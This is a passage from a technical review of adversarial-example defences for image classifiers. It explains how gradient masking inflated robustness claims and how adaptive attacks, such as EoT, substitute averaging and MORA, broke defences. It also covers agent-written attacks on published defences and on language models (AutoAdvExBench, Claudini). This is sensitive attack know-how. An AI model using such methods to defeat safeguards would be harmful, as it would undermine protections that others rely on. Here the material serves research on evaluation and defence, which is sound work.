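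Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But designers often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied when told of the new attacks on their defences, and all twelve agreed that the attacks worked. The original tests had missed the weaknesses for very different reasons, from rounding errors to attacks that stopped too early.

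### Activation functions that spoil the gradient

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks whose units saturate, an idea they took from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. A saturated unit's response is so close to its maximum or minimum that a small change in the input hardly affects it. This should help if deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Nayebi and Ganguli reported state-of-the-art robustness to gradient attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without adversarial training.

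Saturation can also hide the gradient from the attacker. Take the sigmoid, a common saturating function:

s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with slope s(1 − s)

At z = 18, s is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a slope of 10⁻⁸ would have been enough, but a slope of zero gives it no direction in which to change the input.

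Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge argued in a comment on the paper that the attacks had failed because of numerical limits like this one. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), attacks succeeded again once the computation was numerically stable. This problem is similar to the one with the logits multiplied by 1,000, but it can occur in any layer.

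Xiao, Zhong and Zheng deliberately disrupted the gradient by replacing the ReLU with "k-winners-take-all" (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest responses in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer's responses are 5.00, 4.99 and 1.00. The output is 5.00, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second response by 0.02, the output becomes 0, 5.01, 0, and the later layers receive a completely different input. For the strongest version, in which each layer kept a tenth of its responses, the designers reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training.

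Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, they changed an image's pixels in a random direction by at most 0.1% of the pixel range and plotted the gap between the correct logit and its closest rival. The plot showed flat steps with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current step, which does not predict the next jump.

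They solved this by estimating the average slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture, with perturbations about as large as the attack budget. This is essentially expectation over transformation (EoT), applied to a network with no randomness. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-18 keeps much more than that after adversarial training, so k-WTA had made the network less robust, probably because the jumps also defeated the PGD attack used in training and the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

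### A front end that deletes pixels

ME-Net deletes random pixels from each picture, then fills the gaps using matrix estimation, a method that assumes the picture's rows and columns follow a few simple patterns. The classifier trains on the reconstructed pictures, which should make it depend less on fine detail.

ME-Net's front end is both random and hard to differentiate. To get around the second problem, its designers computed gradients as if the front end left the picture unchanged, a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With this attack, Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 50% for a version with adversarial training. But each gradient came from a single random set of deleted pixels, and the next run would delete different ones. Averaging 40 gradients at each step cut the two figures to 15% and 32%. The same ResNet-18 scored over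 40% with adversarial training alone, so the front end had made adversarial training less effective.

The remaining 15% seems to be real. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the front end and attacked the classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary ResNet would have scored close to zero. Training on damaged pictures therefore made the classifier slightly robust, and deleting pixels at test time added little. VOneResNet50 similarly kept part of its robustness when its designers switched off the noise after training.

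### Networks trained to disagree

Like the voting layers of the multi-resolution ResNet, an ensemble of separate networks should be hard to fool if its members have different weaknesses.

One such ensemble, ADP, trains its member networks to disagree about the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should mask gradients, but noticed that the designers' attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value that started at the wrong edge of its allowed range could get no further than the middle. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and running the attack three times per picture cut it to 7%. For the remaining pictures, they used an attack that starts from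 a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, which cut accuracy to 0%.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The vote changes only when a network changes its predicted class, so it provides little gradient for an attack to follow. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the vote with an average of the networks' probabilities and ran PGD on that average. The resulting images also fooled the original vote, reducing accuracy to 1.5% with perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). Zhang and colleagues later used a similar substitution against CrossMax.

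Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, looked for an attack that would work on ensembles in general. They identified two obstacles. First, softmax probabilities flatten out when a network is confident, which makes the gradient very small. Second, networks trained to have different weaknesses have gradients that point in different directions and partly cancel when added. But an attacker doesn't need to fool every network. In ensembles of eight, fooling three was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough when it added logits.

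Their attack, MORA, therefore concentrates on the networks that are easiest to push. For an ensemble of M networks that averages probabilities, each network that is still correct gets the weight

w = r(1 + c − r) / M

where c is the probability it gives the correct class and r the probability it gives the strongest rival. A network with c = 0.99 and r = 0.005 gets a weight of about 0.01/M. One with c = 0.5 and r = 0.4 gets 0.44/M, which is 44 times as much. Networks that already give the wrong answer get no weight. The attack applies these weights to the logits, which do not flatten out as probabilities do, and updates them at every step.

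The table gives results in per cent for ensembles of eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 and averaged probabilities. Yu and colleagues reproduced the original test for TRS, and the other original-test figures come from the defences' designers.

| Ensemble | Unaltered | Original test | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.5 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| GAL | 92.5 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
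| TRS | 73.0 | 23.6 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| DVERGE | 91.7 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 55.6 |

DVERGE held up well, but it is the closest of the four to adversarial training, because each of its networks trains on adversarial examples made for the others. The perturbation budget is also small. At a budget of 0.02, still below the usual limit, most of the ensembles had accuracy at or near 0%.

Of the ways to combine networks, majority voting gave the most misleading robustness scores. A three-network ADP ensemble with voting scored 41.6% in a repeat of the original test, but only 6.1% under AutoAttack and 0.3% under MORA. For most of the ensembles, voting was less robust than averaging probabilities or adding logits.

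Adding more networks did not reliably help either. Yu and colleagues tested versions of DVERGE with full adversarial training at a budget of 0.03. Going from three networks to eight raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 42.7% to 39.4%.

### A front end that does almost nothing

All of these designs contain something that a careful reader might suspect, such as a jumpy activation function, random deletion or a vote. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, got an even stronger effect from ordinary, smooth parts. They placed a small convolutional network, originally designed to remove noise from pictures, in front of a classifier that they had already trained. The front end has a skip connection like the shortcut in a ResNet, so its output is

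f(x) = x + c(x)

where c(x) is a learned correction. Skip connections normally make it easier for gradients to pass through a network.

They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples from PGD, with a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶ and for at most one pass through the data. The front end changed each picture very little, so the classifier kept its clean accuracy.

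The table shows the results in per cent for single networks whose classifiers had only ordinary training. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. PGD ran for 50 steps from five starting points.

| Classifier behind the front end | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
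| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

The adaptive attack leaves out the front end when it computes gradients. This works because the front end's output f(x) is nearly equal to its input x, so a picture that fools the classifier still fools it after passing through the front end. Without a front end, PGD alone reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers to about 0%.

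A front end can change a picture very little and still ruin the gradient if its small correction varies quickly. Suppose the correction to a pixel value x is 0.001 · sin(5000x). It never moves the value by more than 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. But its slope swings between −5 and +5, so the slope of the whole front end swings between −4 and +6 and keeps changing sign. A real front end is more complicated, but training could lead it to learn a similar correction, because the front end cannot change the classifier and the easiest way to reduce the loss on PGD's examples may be to make PGD produce ineffective ones.

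The full AutoAttack suite would have exposed these single networks because it includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Boytsov and colleagues got past the full suite too, by building three such networks and choosing one at random for each prediction or gradient the attacker requested. Square Attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it if the loss moves in the attacker's favour, but this comparison is unreliable when the two losses may come from different networks. Three ordinary ResNet-18s without front ends, also chosen at random, scored 76% under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD, which uses gradients. The front end therefore blocks the gradient attacks and the random choice blocks Square Attack, but neither makes the classifiers much harder to fool.

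The best random ensembles with ordinary classifiers behind the front ends scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. The test combined Square Attack with the gradient attacks from AutoAttack's version for random networks. The best RobustBench entries listed for comparison scored 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6% on the same datasets. Under the adaptive attack, the ensembles scored 5% or less.

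The most extreme result came from classifiers adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. A random ensemble of three scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under the same AutoAttack test at 8/255, compared with 94.4% on clean images. Boytsov and colleagues then made adversarial examples for the classifiers alone and gave them to the complete ensemble, which scored 18.2%. The adversarial training probably accounts for that 18.2%, since ensembles without it scored close to zero. With classifiers trained at 8/255, the ensemble scored 80.2% under AutoAttack and 45.2% on the examples made for the classifiers alone. These tests used only 500 CIFAR pictures or 200 ImageNet ones, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

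Random choice alone did not protect against AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built an ensemble from three different architectures, with adversarial training at 8/255 and no front ends. It scored 64% under plain PGD but 47% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over many runs. Its members averaged 52% when attacked individually with PGD.

RobustBench does not accept randomized networks, but a designer can still run AutoAttack on one and publish the score. AutoAttack gives only a warning that is easy to miss, and the version it recommends for these networks has no gradient-free attack to detect gradient masking.

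### Tests for gradient masking

Some of these defences showed the usual warning signs of gradient masking, such as accuracy that stays too high when the budget is very large. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier's true accuracy on CIFAR-10 can exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues studied an ensemble that used error-correcting codes to combine its members and had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Its designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but overlooked that it stopped falling too soon. An unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms caused the masking. After removing it and strengthening the attack, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%. The front-end networks of Boytsov and colleagues showed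 the same warning sign, keeping some accuracy even at a budget of 1.

Running an attack with more steps and restarts tests whether it has converged. If accuracy keeps falling, as it did for ADP, the earlier accuracy figure was too high. If the loss jumps around without improving, as it did for k-WTA, more steps alone are unlikely to help. Plotting the loss around a few images can then show whether the surface is flat, jagged or smooth, but the plot covers only one or two directions out of thousands, so a smooth surface is weak evidence that the gradients are useful.

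Black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, should normally do worse than gradient attacks. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% when the attacker estimated gradients from differences in the loss. For an ordinary classifier with the front end, the order reversed, and accuracy was 88% under PGD and 5% under estimated gradients.

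The k-WTA designers tested their defence with perturbations made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two training runs can produce networks with quite different weaknesses. They note that even the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Attacks that query the defended network itself are more informative, unless the network is randomised.

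All these tests look for indirect signs that an evaluation is unreliable. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed something closer to a unit test, which checks a piece of code against a known correct output. The tester keeps most of the defended network but replaces its final layer with a new two-class classifier, built so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget for each test picture. The tester then runs the original attack on this modified network. An attack that often fails here is too weak to support any claim about the real network. The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

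The unit test checks the attack, so passing it does not prove that the defence is robust. The modified network may also be easier to attack than the original, especially if the tester replaced the layer where the masking happens. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, as with the checklist that Popovic and colleagues defeated.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks because, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had already been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that the researchers broke completely. This is a strong argument against relying on any fixed tool, but it applies less to an AI agent that can read a defence's code, write a new attack and revise it when it fails.

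AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents break defences. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simpler ones written as teaching exercises. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to write a program that alters the pictures. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the network's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

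Carlini and colleagues divided the task into the four steps a human attacker would take. The agent has to get the network running, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step lowers its accuracy, and then build a full iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

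Some of these failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures came from misunderstanding the problem. For one defence, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the picture's pixels, which runs without errors but does not help find an attack. The agent also never found the right fix for networks with uninformative gradients, which is the problem adaptive attacks most often have to solve.

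The agents broke a much larger share of the exercises than of the published defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the published defences. In a later version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the published defences. Together, their agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the published defences.

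A score of 100% on the published defences may be impossible, because the list includes networks with ordinary adversarial training that may really keep more than half their accuracy under attack. The 37% is also from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it probably understates what agents can do now. *Auto-ART*, a review from April 2026, still lists the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem, but the figures it cites are from early 2025. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed attacks on language models that beat more than thirty existing methods, mostly by recombining parts of those methods. It proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

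In AutoAdvExBench, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of a k-WTA network from 85.0% to 2.0%, although a successful attack was already public and may have been in Claude's training data. Against the multi-resolution ResNet, the best result in the first version of the study was a drop from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues had already lowered that network's accuracy much further with a hand-designed attack.

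## Adaptive attacks on the multi-resolution ResNet

Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr attacked the multi-resolution ResNet in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), three months after the network appeared. They reported that their attack cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The 4% and 1% figures were wrong because a bug had let the attack change images far more than the budget allows. A corrected attack, published in February 2025, cut robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, still far below what the network's designers had reported.

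### The budget error

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, and each round began with the picture that the previous round had produced. This is legitimate as long as the attacker keeps measuring the change from the original picture. If x is the original, xₙ the picture after round n, and ε the budget, every round has to satisfy

‖xₙ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The code enforced a different rule:

‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ε

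*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the mistake to the loop around PGD. The PGD function correctly clipped its result to within 8/255 of the picture it received, but after the first round the loop gave it the already altered picture instead of the original. Each round could therefore add another 8/255, for a total of up to 8n/255 after n rounds.

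A budget of 8/255 allows a red value of 120 to move between 112 and 128. After two rounds it could be anywhere from 104 to 136, after ten rounds from 40 to 200, and after twenty rounds any value. When Fort reran the code, the largest changes were about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Fort's note includes a visibly damaged picture that the attack changed by 83/255.

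From the sixteenth round on, an attacker could turn every picture the same uniform grey, so scores of 4% and 1% would be unremarkable for any network. The attack may have fooled the network on some pictures in the first round, while the perturbation was still within the budget, but the published totals don't separate those pictures from the rest.

Fort found the bug after writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the size of the perturbation. This version did not reproduce the published results, so Fort read the original code, which was then in a private repository. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called the bug "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. Fort's note followed on 22 January 2025. The corrected evaluation, dated 4 February, includes the attackers' account of the bug and adds Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and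 Matthias Hein as authors. Croce and Hein had written AutoAttack, the suite on which the network had originally scored highly.

The correction raised the network's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 1% to 14%. Better attacks should only lower this figure, provided that every adversarial example is within the budget. One line of code can check this by subtracting the original image from the attacked one and finding the largest difference. Anyone who had the attacked images could have caught the mistake, which is a good reason to publish them alongside the attack.

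### Why the network's gradients mislead an attacker

Zhang and colleagues attribute the network's high AutoAttack scores to gradient masking caused by the random front end and the way the network combines its layers. They plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface on which many PGD steps achieve nothing, as with k-WTA.

The front end can produce such spikes because it makes new random choices on every run, so the loss can change between two runs on the same picture.

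CrossMax, the voting rule, would mislead an attacker even if the noise stayed fixed. After its first step, each layer's favourite class has a relative score of 0 and the others have negative ones. The second step subtracts the same number from every layer's score for a class, which does not change their order, so the result simplifies to

combined score = (k-th highest relative score) − (highest relative score)

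Each class's combined score therefore depends on only two layers. With k = 3, as in the designers' released code, suppose the three best relative scores for "dog" are −1, −2 and −3. The combined score is −3 − (−1) = −2. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" can raise the combined score to −1.5 by raising the third-best score from −3 to −2.5. Lowering the best score from −1 to −1.5 has the same effect, but it makes that layer less likely to answer "dog". The gradient gives both changes equal weight, so part of each attack step undoes progress in the layer that was closest to answering "dog".

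The gradient for the correct class can vanish. If at least three layers put "cat" first, each of them gives it a relative score of exactly 0, so the combined score is also 0. A small change to the picture leaves it at 0, so the attacker can't tell how to lower it. Noise also hinders the attacker, because it changes which layer comes third from one run to the next, and the gradient then jumps to a different layer.

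Averaging the layers avoids both problems, because every layer contributes to every class score and a change that raises any layer's score for "dog" also raises the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore made their adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averaged its layers instead of using CrossMax, then tested them on the real network. The copy had the same layers and weights, so a perturbation that pushed most of its layers towards a wrong class was likely to push the CrossMax output towards that class too.

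This substitution does not always work. If one layer changes the average by giving a wrong class an enormous score, CrossMax will probably ignore that layer, as its designers intended. Such failures weaken the attack, so they cannot make the network look less robust than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a unit test of the kind Zimmermann and colleagues proposed, and the attack found the adversarial examples known to exist for only 60% of the pictures. An attack that misses 40% of such examples could make a network with no robustness look about 40% robust.

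### The corrected results

Zhang and colleagues improved their attack in steps, keeping every perturbed image within 8/255 of the original. The table gives the network's robust accuracy in per cent after each step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples made on the averaging copy | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over random runs (EoT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
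| With further refinements | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, even though AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD. Su and Kempe saw the same result in their noisy networks, and the likely cause is again that AutoAttack relies on a single run.

Replacing CrossMax with an average lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 points on CIFAR-100. Adding EoT then lowered it by only five and three more points, respectively, which is surprisingly little for a network with so much noise. PGD may already get part of the benefit of averaging, since each step uses fresh noise and the steps add up. EoT might also have lowered accuracy more if Zhang and colleagues had added it before removing CrossMax.

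The further refinements lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by another 16 points. An attacker who had stopped after the standard techniques would have reported 27.5%, about two and a half times the final figure. The refinements may not have exposed every weakness, so the last row is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

These results come from 100 test pictures, fewer than the 128 that the designers used for most of their own tests. The standard errors of the final figures are

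√(0.109 × 0.891 / 100) ≈ 0.031 and √(0.136 × 0.864 / 100) ≈ 0.034

or about three percentage points each. The attack's true result could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and from 7% to 20% on CIFAR-100. This uncertainty is far too small to rescue the original scores of 62% and 48%.

The comparison between the two datasets is unreliable. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and is harder to classify, so the network should be less robust on it, yet it scored almost three points higher. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that a stronger attack on CIFAR-100 was possible.

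The multi-resolution ResNet's 10.9% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is barely better than that of a network that always predicts the same class. But an ordinary ResNet would score close to zero, so the multi-resolution ResNet does resist the attack on a few images. ME-Net did too when Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 15% at the same budget. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44% under AutoAttack.

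Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to build a robust network, while Boytsov and colleagues built theirs to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses. Both networks scored highly against AutoAttack, so a high score doesn't show which kind a network is.

### A reproduction at ETH Zürich

Jabary's thesis, dated 1 January 2025, appeared between Tramèr's acknowledgement and the corrected attack. It is only partly independent evidence, since Jabary used the designers' code for the final experiments and thanks Carlini for advice on choosing attacks. The designers had illustrated their results with the single-step fast gradient sign method. Jabary tested both that method and PGD on CIFAR-10.

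The single-step attack cut the network's accuracy to around 25%, and PGD cut it almost to zero. Jabary found that accuracy fell most when PGD targeted the final layer or an intermediate layer in networks trained without the combination of random noise, shuffled resolutions and light adversarial training. Networks trained with all three lost much less accuracy under the same attacks, so Jabary concludes that the design still needs adversarial training.

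Jabary also reports that attacks on the layers' combined vote were generally ineffective, and treats this as a strength of the design. The corrected attack suggests that gradient masking may be the reason, because CrossMax spoils the gradient for anyone who attacks the vote directly. Jabary did not try making adversarial examples on a copy that used averaging instead of CrossMax, which would have helped to distinguish masking from real robustness. The well-trained networks might have lost much more accuracy under that attack.

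The thesis includes one test that does not depend on gradients. Jabary covered pictures with grids of semi-transparent coloured triangles, similar to the patterns hCaptcha uses to stop bots from recognising its images. These changes are plainly visible and far exceed 8/255, but Jabary could still identify every picture with the triangles at half opacity. Each doubling of the opacity lowered the network's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. The network with the full training combination stayed above 50% accuracy even with the strongest pattern.

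An ordinary ResNet did better, at nearly 80%, when Jabary trained it on the same patterns used in the test. It lost this advantage on other patterns, while the multi-resolution ResNet handled all of them. This is some evidence that the design helps against unexpected damage, which is a different and easier problem than resisting an attacker who searches for the network's weaknesses. The comparison also includes Jabary's training combination, so the architecture may explain only part of the benefit.

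Jabary's group, ETH-DISCO, has released the code and a set of trained weights, but those weights may be a poor test of the original design. The model card on Hugging Face lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and 16 passes through the training pictures. The designers used a lower rate and six passes, and they had found that fine-tuning at a higher rate or for longer made their network less robust, so the released weights may have lost some robustness in training. The card also describes the network as a ResNet152, whereas the thesis describes a ResNet-50, so a follow-up using these weights would first need to establish which network they belong to.

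### How much robustness could a stronger version have?

Fort's main objection, apart from the bug, is that the outsiders attacked a weak version of the defence, taken from a public notebook that Fort describes as a quick demonstration. Fort's own test used all 54 layers of the ResNet152 described in the original paper. Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under an adaptive attack limited to 8/255.

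This figure is compatible with the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues later measured on the released version. The 54-layer network may be more robust, or Fort's attack may have been weaker. We cannot tell which, because Fort's note does not give the number of test images or explain how the attack dealt with noise and CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues' attack still left 22.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after they switched to the averaging copy, and they had to do more work to reach 13.6%.

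More layers should help if the attacker has to fool each one separately, but the 54 layers are not independent, because a perturbation made for one also harms its neighbours. The benefit also depends on the voting rule. If k stays at 3, any class that three layers rank first gets a combined score of 0. An attacker who made three of the 54 layers rank "dog" first could then tie it with "cat", and the answer would depend on how the software breaks ties. If the rule took the median across layers instead, the attacker would have to change many more of them. Fort's note does not specify which rule the 54-layer network used.

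The preliminary figure, a little above 20%, is less than half of the 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported, so even if it is right, it does not support the original claim. Fort calls the remaining robustness "non-trivial", and the corrected attack's result on CIFAR-100 is consistent with that description, since random guessing would score only 1%.

The outsiders also could not attack the combinations of three self-ensembles that gave the designers' best results, because those models had not been released. I expect the adversarially trained versions to keep more accuracy under attack than the released one, but because adversarial training usually works, that would be little evidence of what the architecture contributes. Combining three networks may also help, but Yu and colleagues found that adding members to an ensemble did not reliably make it more robust.

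Fort does not seem to have followed up the preliminary result with a full evaluation. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists the original defence as a 2024 workshop paper. Fort's later entries there cover attacks on language models and the use of more computation at test time for robustness. If the designers released the weights of the 54-layer network, outsiders could settle the question fairly easily by running the corrected attack on a thousand or more pictures and publishing the altered pictures for others to check.

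### Do interpretable attacks imply robustness?

Fort also questions whether all successful attacks on the network should count as failures. The usual test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what people see in a picture. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two CIFAR-100 pictures that an attack had altered within that limit. The network had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, overwhelmingly made the same mistakes.

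If people agree that a picture now shows a road, it seems unfair to count the network's answer of "road" as an error. The demonstration makes such cases worth testing for, but it is weak evidence that they are common, because it used only two pictures, which Fort chose, and a limited set of answers. CIFAR pictures are also tiny, so the sea might have looked like a mountain before the attack. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the unaltered pictures and offer them the full list of classes. Controlled experiments, covered in a later section, have found that small perturbations can influence people's choices.

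The designers' CIFAR-100 self-ensemble classified about 66% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the corrected attack reduced its accuracy to about 14%, a loss of 52 points. Getting back to the original 48% would mean recovering 34 of those points, so roughly two-thirds of the successful attacks would have to change what people see as well. Fort says that this happens "not infrequently", which falls well short of two-thirds, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations were interpretable.

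Any new way of counting would have to apply to competing networks too. Attacks on adversarially trained networks also often produce recognisable features, so their scores would probably rise. The multi-resolution ResNet would move up the ranking only if its errors matched human perception more often than theirs, and nobody has measured whether this is the case.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis holds that a network is robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people. Simple attacks on their network did produce recognisable pictures, but the corrected attack fooled the same kind of network on most pictures with changes of at most 8/255. The hypothesis therefore failed when used to predict robustness from how simple attacks look.

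Fort and Lakshminarayanan could defend the hypothesis by applying it to all successful attacks, including the strongest. The corrected results would not refute this version, because many of the perturbations that fooled the network made no sense to people. But it would no longer be much use for evaluating a defence. To check that all successful attacks make sense, a researcher would first have to find the strongest ones, which would already give a good estimate of the network's robustness.

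The converse claim, that robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, has better support. A network that ignores small, meaningless changes has to base its decisions on larger features, so an attack has to alter those features. Perturbations that look like static are therefore a reason to suspect that a network is fragile.

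## Comparing architectures under the same adversarial training

Most of the defences described so far were meant to replace adversarial training, but none came close to matching it at the usual budgets. A more modest aim is to find architectures that benefit more from adversarial training. Researchers test this by training several networks with the same adversarial recipe, changing one architectural feature at a time, and attacking all the networks in the same way. The gains are usually one to four points per feature, which is far less than the designers of new defences have claimed but much easier to believe.

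### What a fixed recipe can show

A training recipe covers everything except the network itself: the attack, the loss, the images, the number of passes through them and settings such as the learning rate. Keeping the recipe fixed isolates the effect of the architecture. The comparison of EVResNet50 with an adversarially trained ResNet50 did not do this, because it changed both the front end and the training. Experimenters also need to control for network size, because larger networks tend to gain more from adversarial training. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) complain in *RobArch* that earlier studies rarely did so, which left the source of the robustness unclear.

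Gradient masking is less of a concern here than in the earlier sections. These networks use ordinary layers, without fresh noise or voting, so AutoAttack works on them as intended. Adversarial training provides a further check, because masking tends to spoil it too, as it did for k-WTA. If AutoAttack still slightly overestimates robustness, it probably does so for both networks, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score.

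The measured advantage of an architecture still depends on the attack. To save time, most of these studies compare single features with PGD and run AutoAttack only on the finished networks. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a reshaped wide ResNet with an ordinary one of about the same size. After standard adversarial training, the reshaped network led by 2.3 points under PGD but by less than one point under AutoAttack.

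These experiments cannot show whether an architecture is robust without adversarial training, since all the networks were trained on adversarial examples. A feature may help only because it makes this kind of training go more smoothly. A shared training recipe can also suit one network better than another, which matters a good deal for activation functions and transformers.

### Depth and width

A wide ResNet for CIFAR images has three stages of residual blocks. Its name gives the number of layers and then the widening factor, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times as many filters per layer as the narrowest version. Designers normally give every stage the same number of blocks and the same widening factor.

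Huang, Wang and colleagues trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. Among networks with about 20 million parameters (adjustable weights), robust accuracy under PGD varied by about six points. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some of those with 20 million. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage by reducing its widening factor from 10 to 4 also raised robust accuracy, from about 52% to 55%, and left only 17 million parameters. However, removing the stage completely lowered robust accuracy by two points.

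They explain this with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of pictures. A small L means that a small change to the picture can change the output only a little. For a network with random weights, they prove that the expected L is at most the product, over all layers, of

(√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the spread of its weights. Narrowing a layer from 640 to 256 filters reduces √h from 25.3 to 16, so the layer's factor falls by 37%. Over the ten layers of the last stage, the bound falls about a hundredfold.

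A hundredfold change in the bound next to a three-point change in accuracy suggests that the bound is very loose. It also doesn't explain why the last stage is special, because narrowing any stage lowers it. In trained networks, Huang, Wang and colleagues found that narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive but not the network as a whole, and narrowing the second made the whole network less sensitive without making it more robust. The finding about the last stage rests on the experiments. (The next section describes networks whose designers control L directly.)

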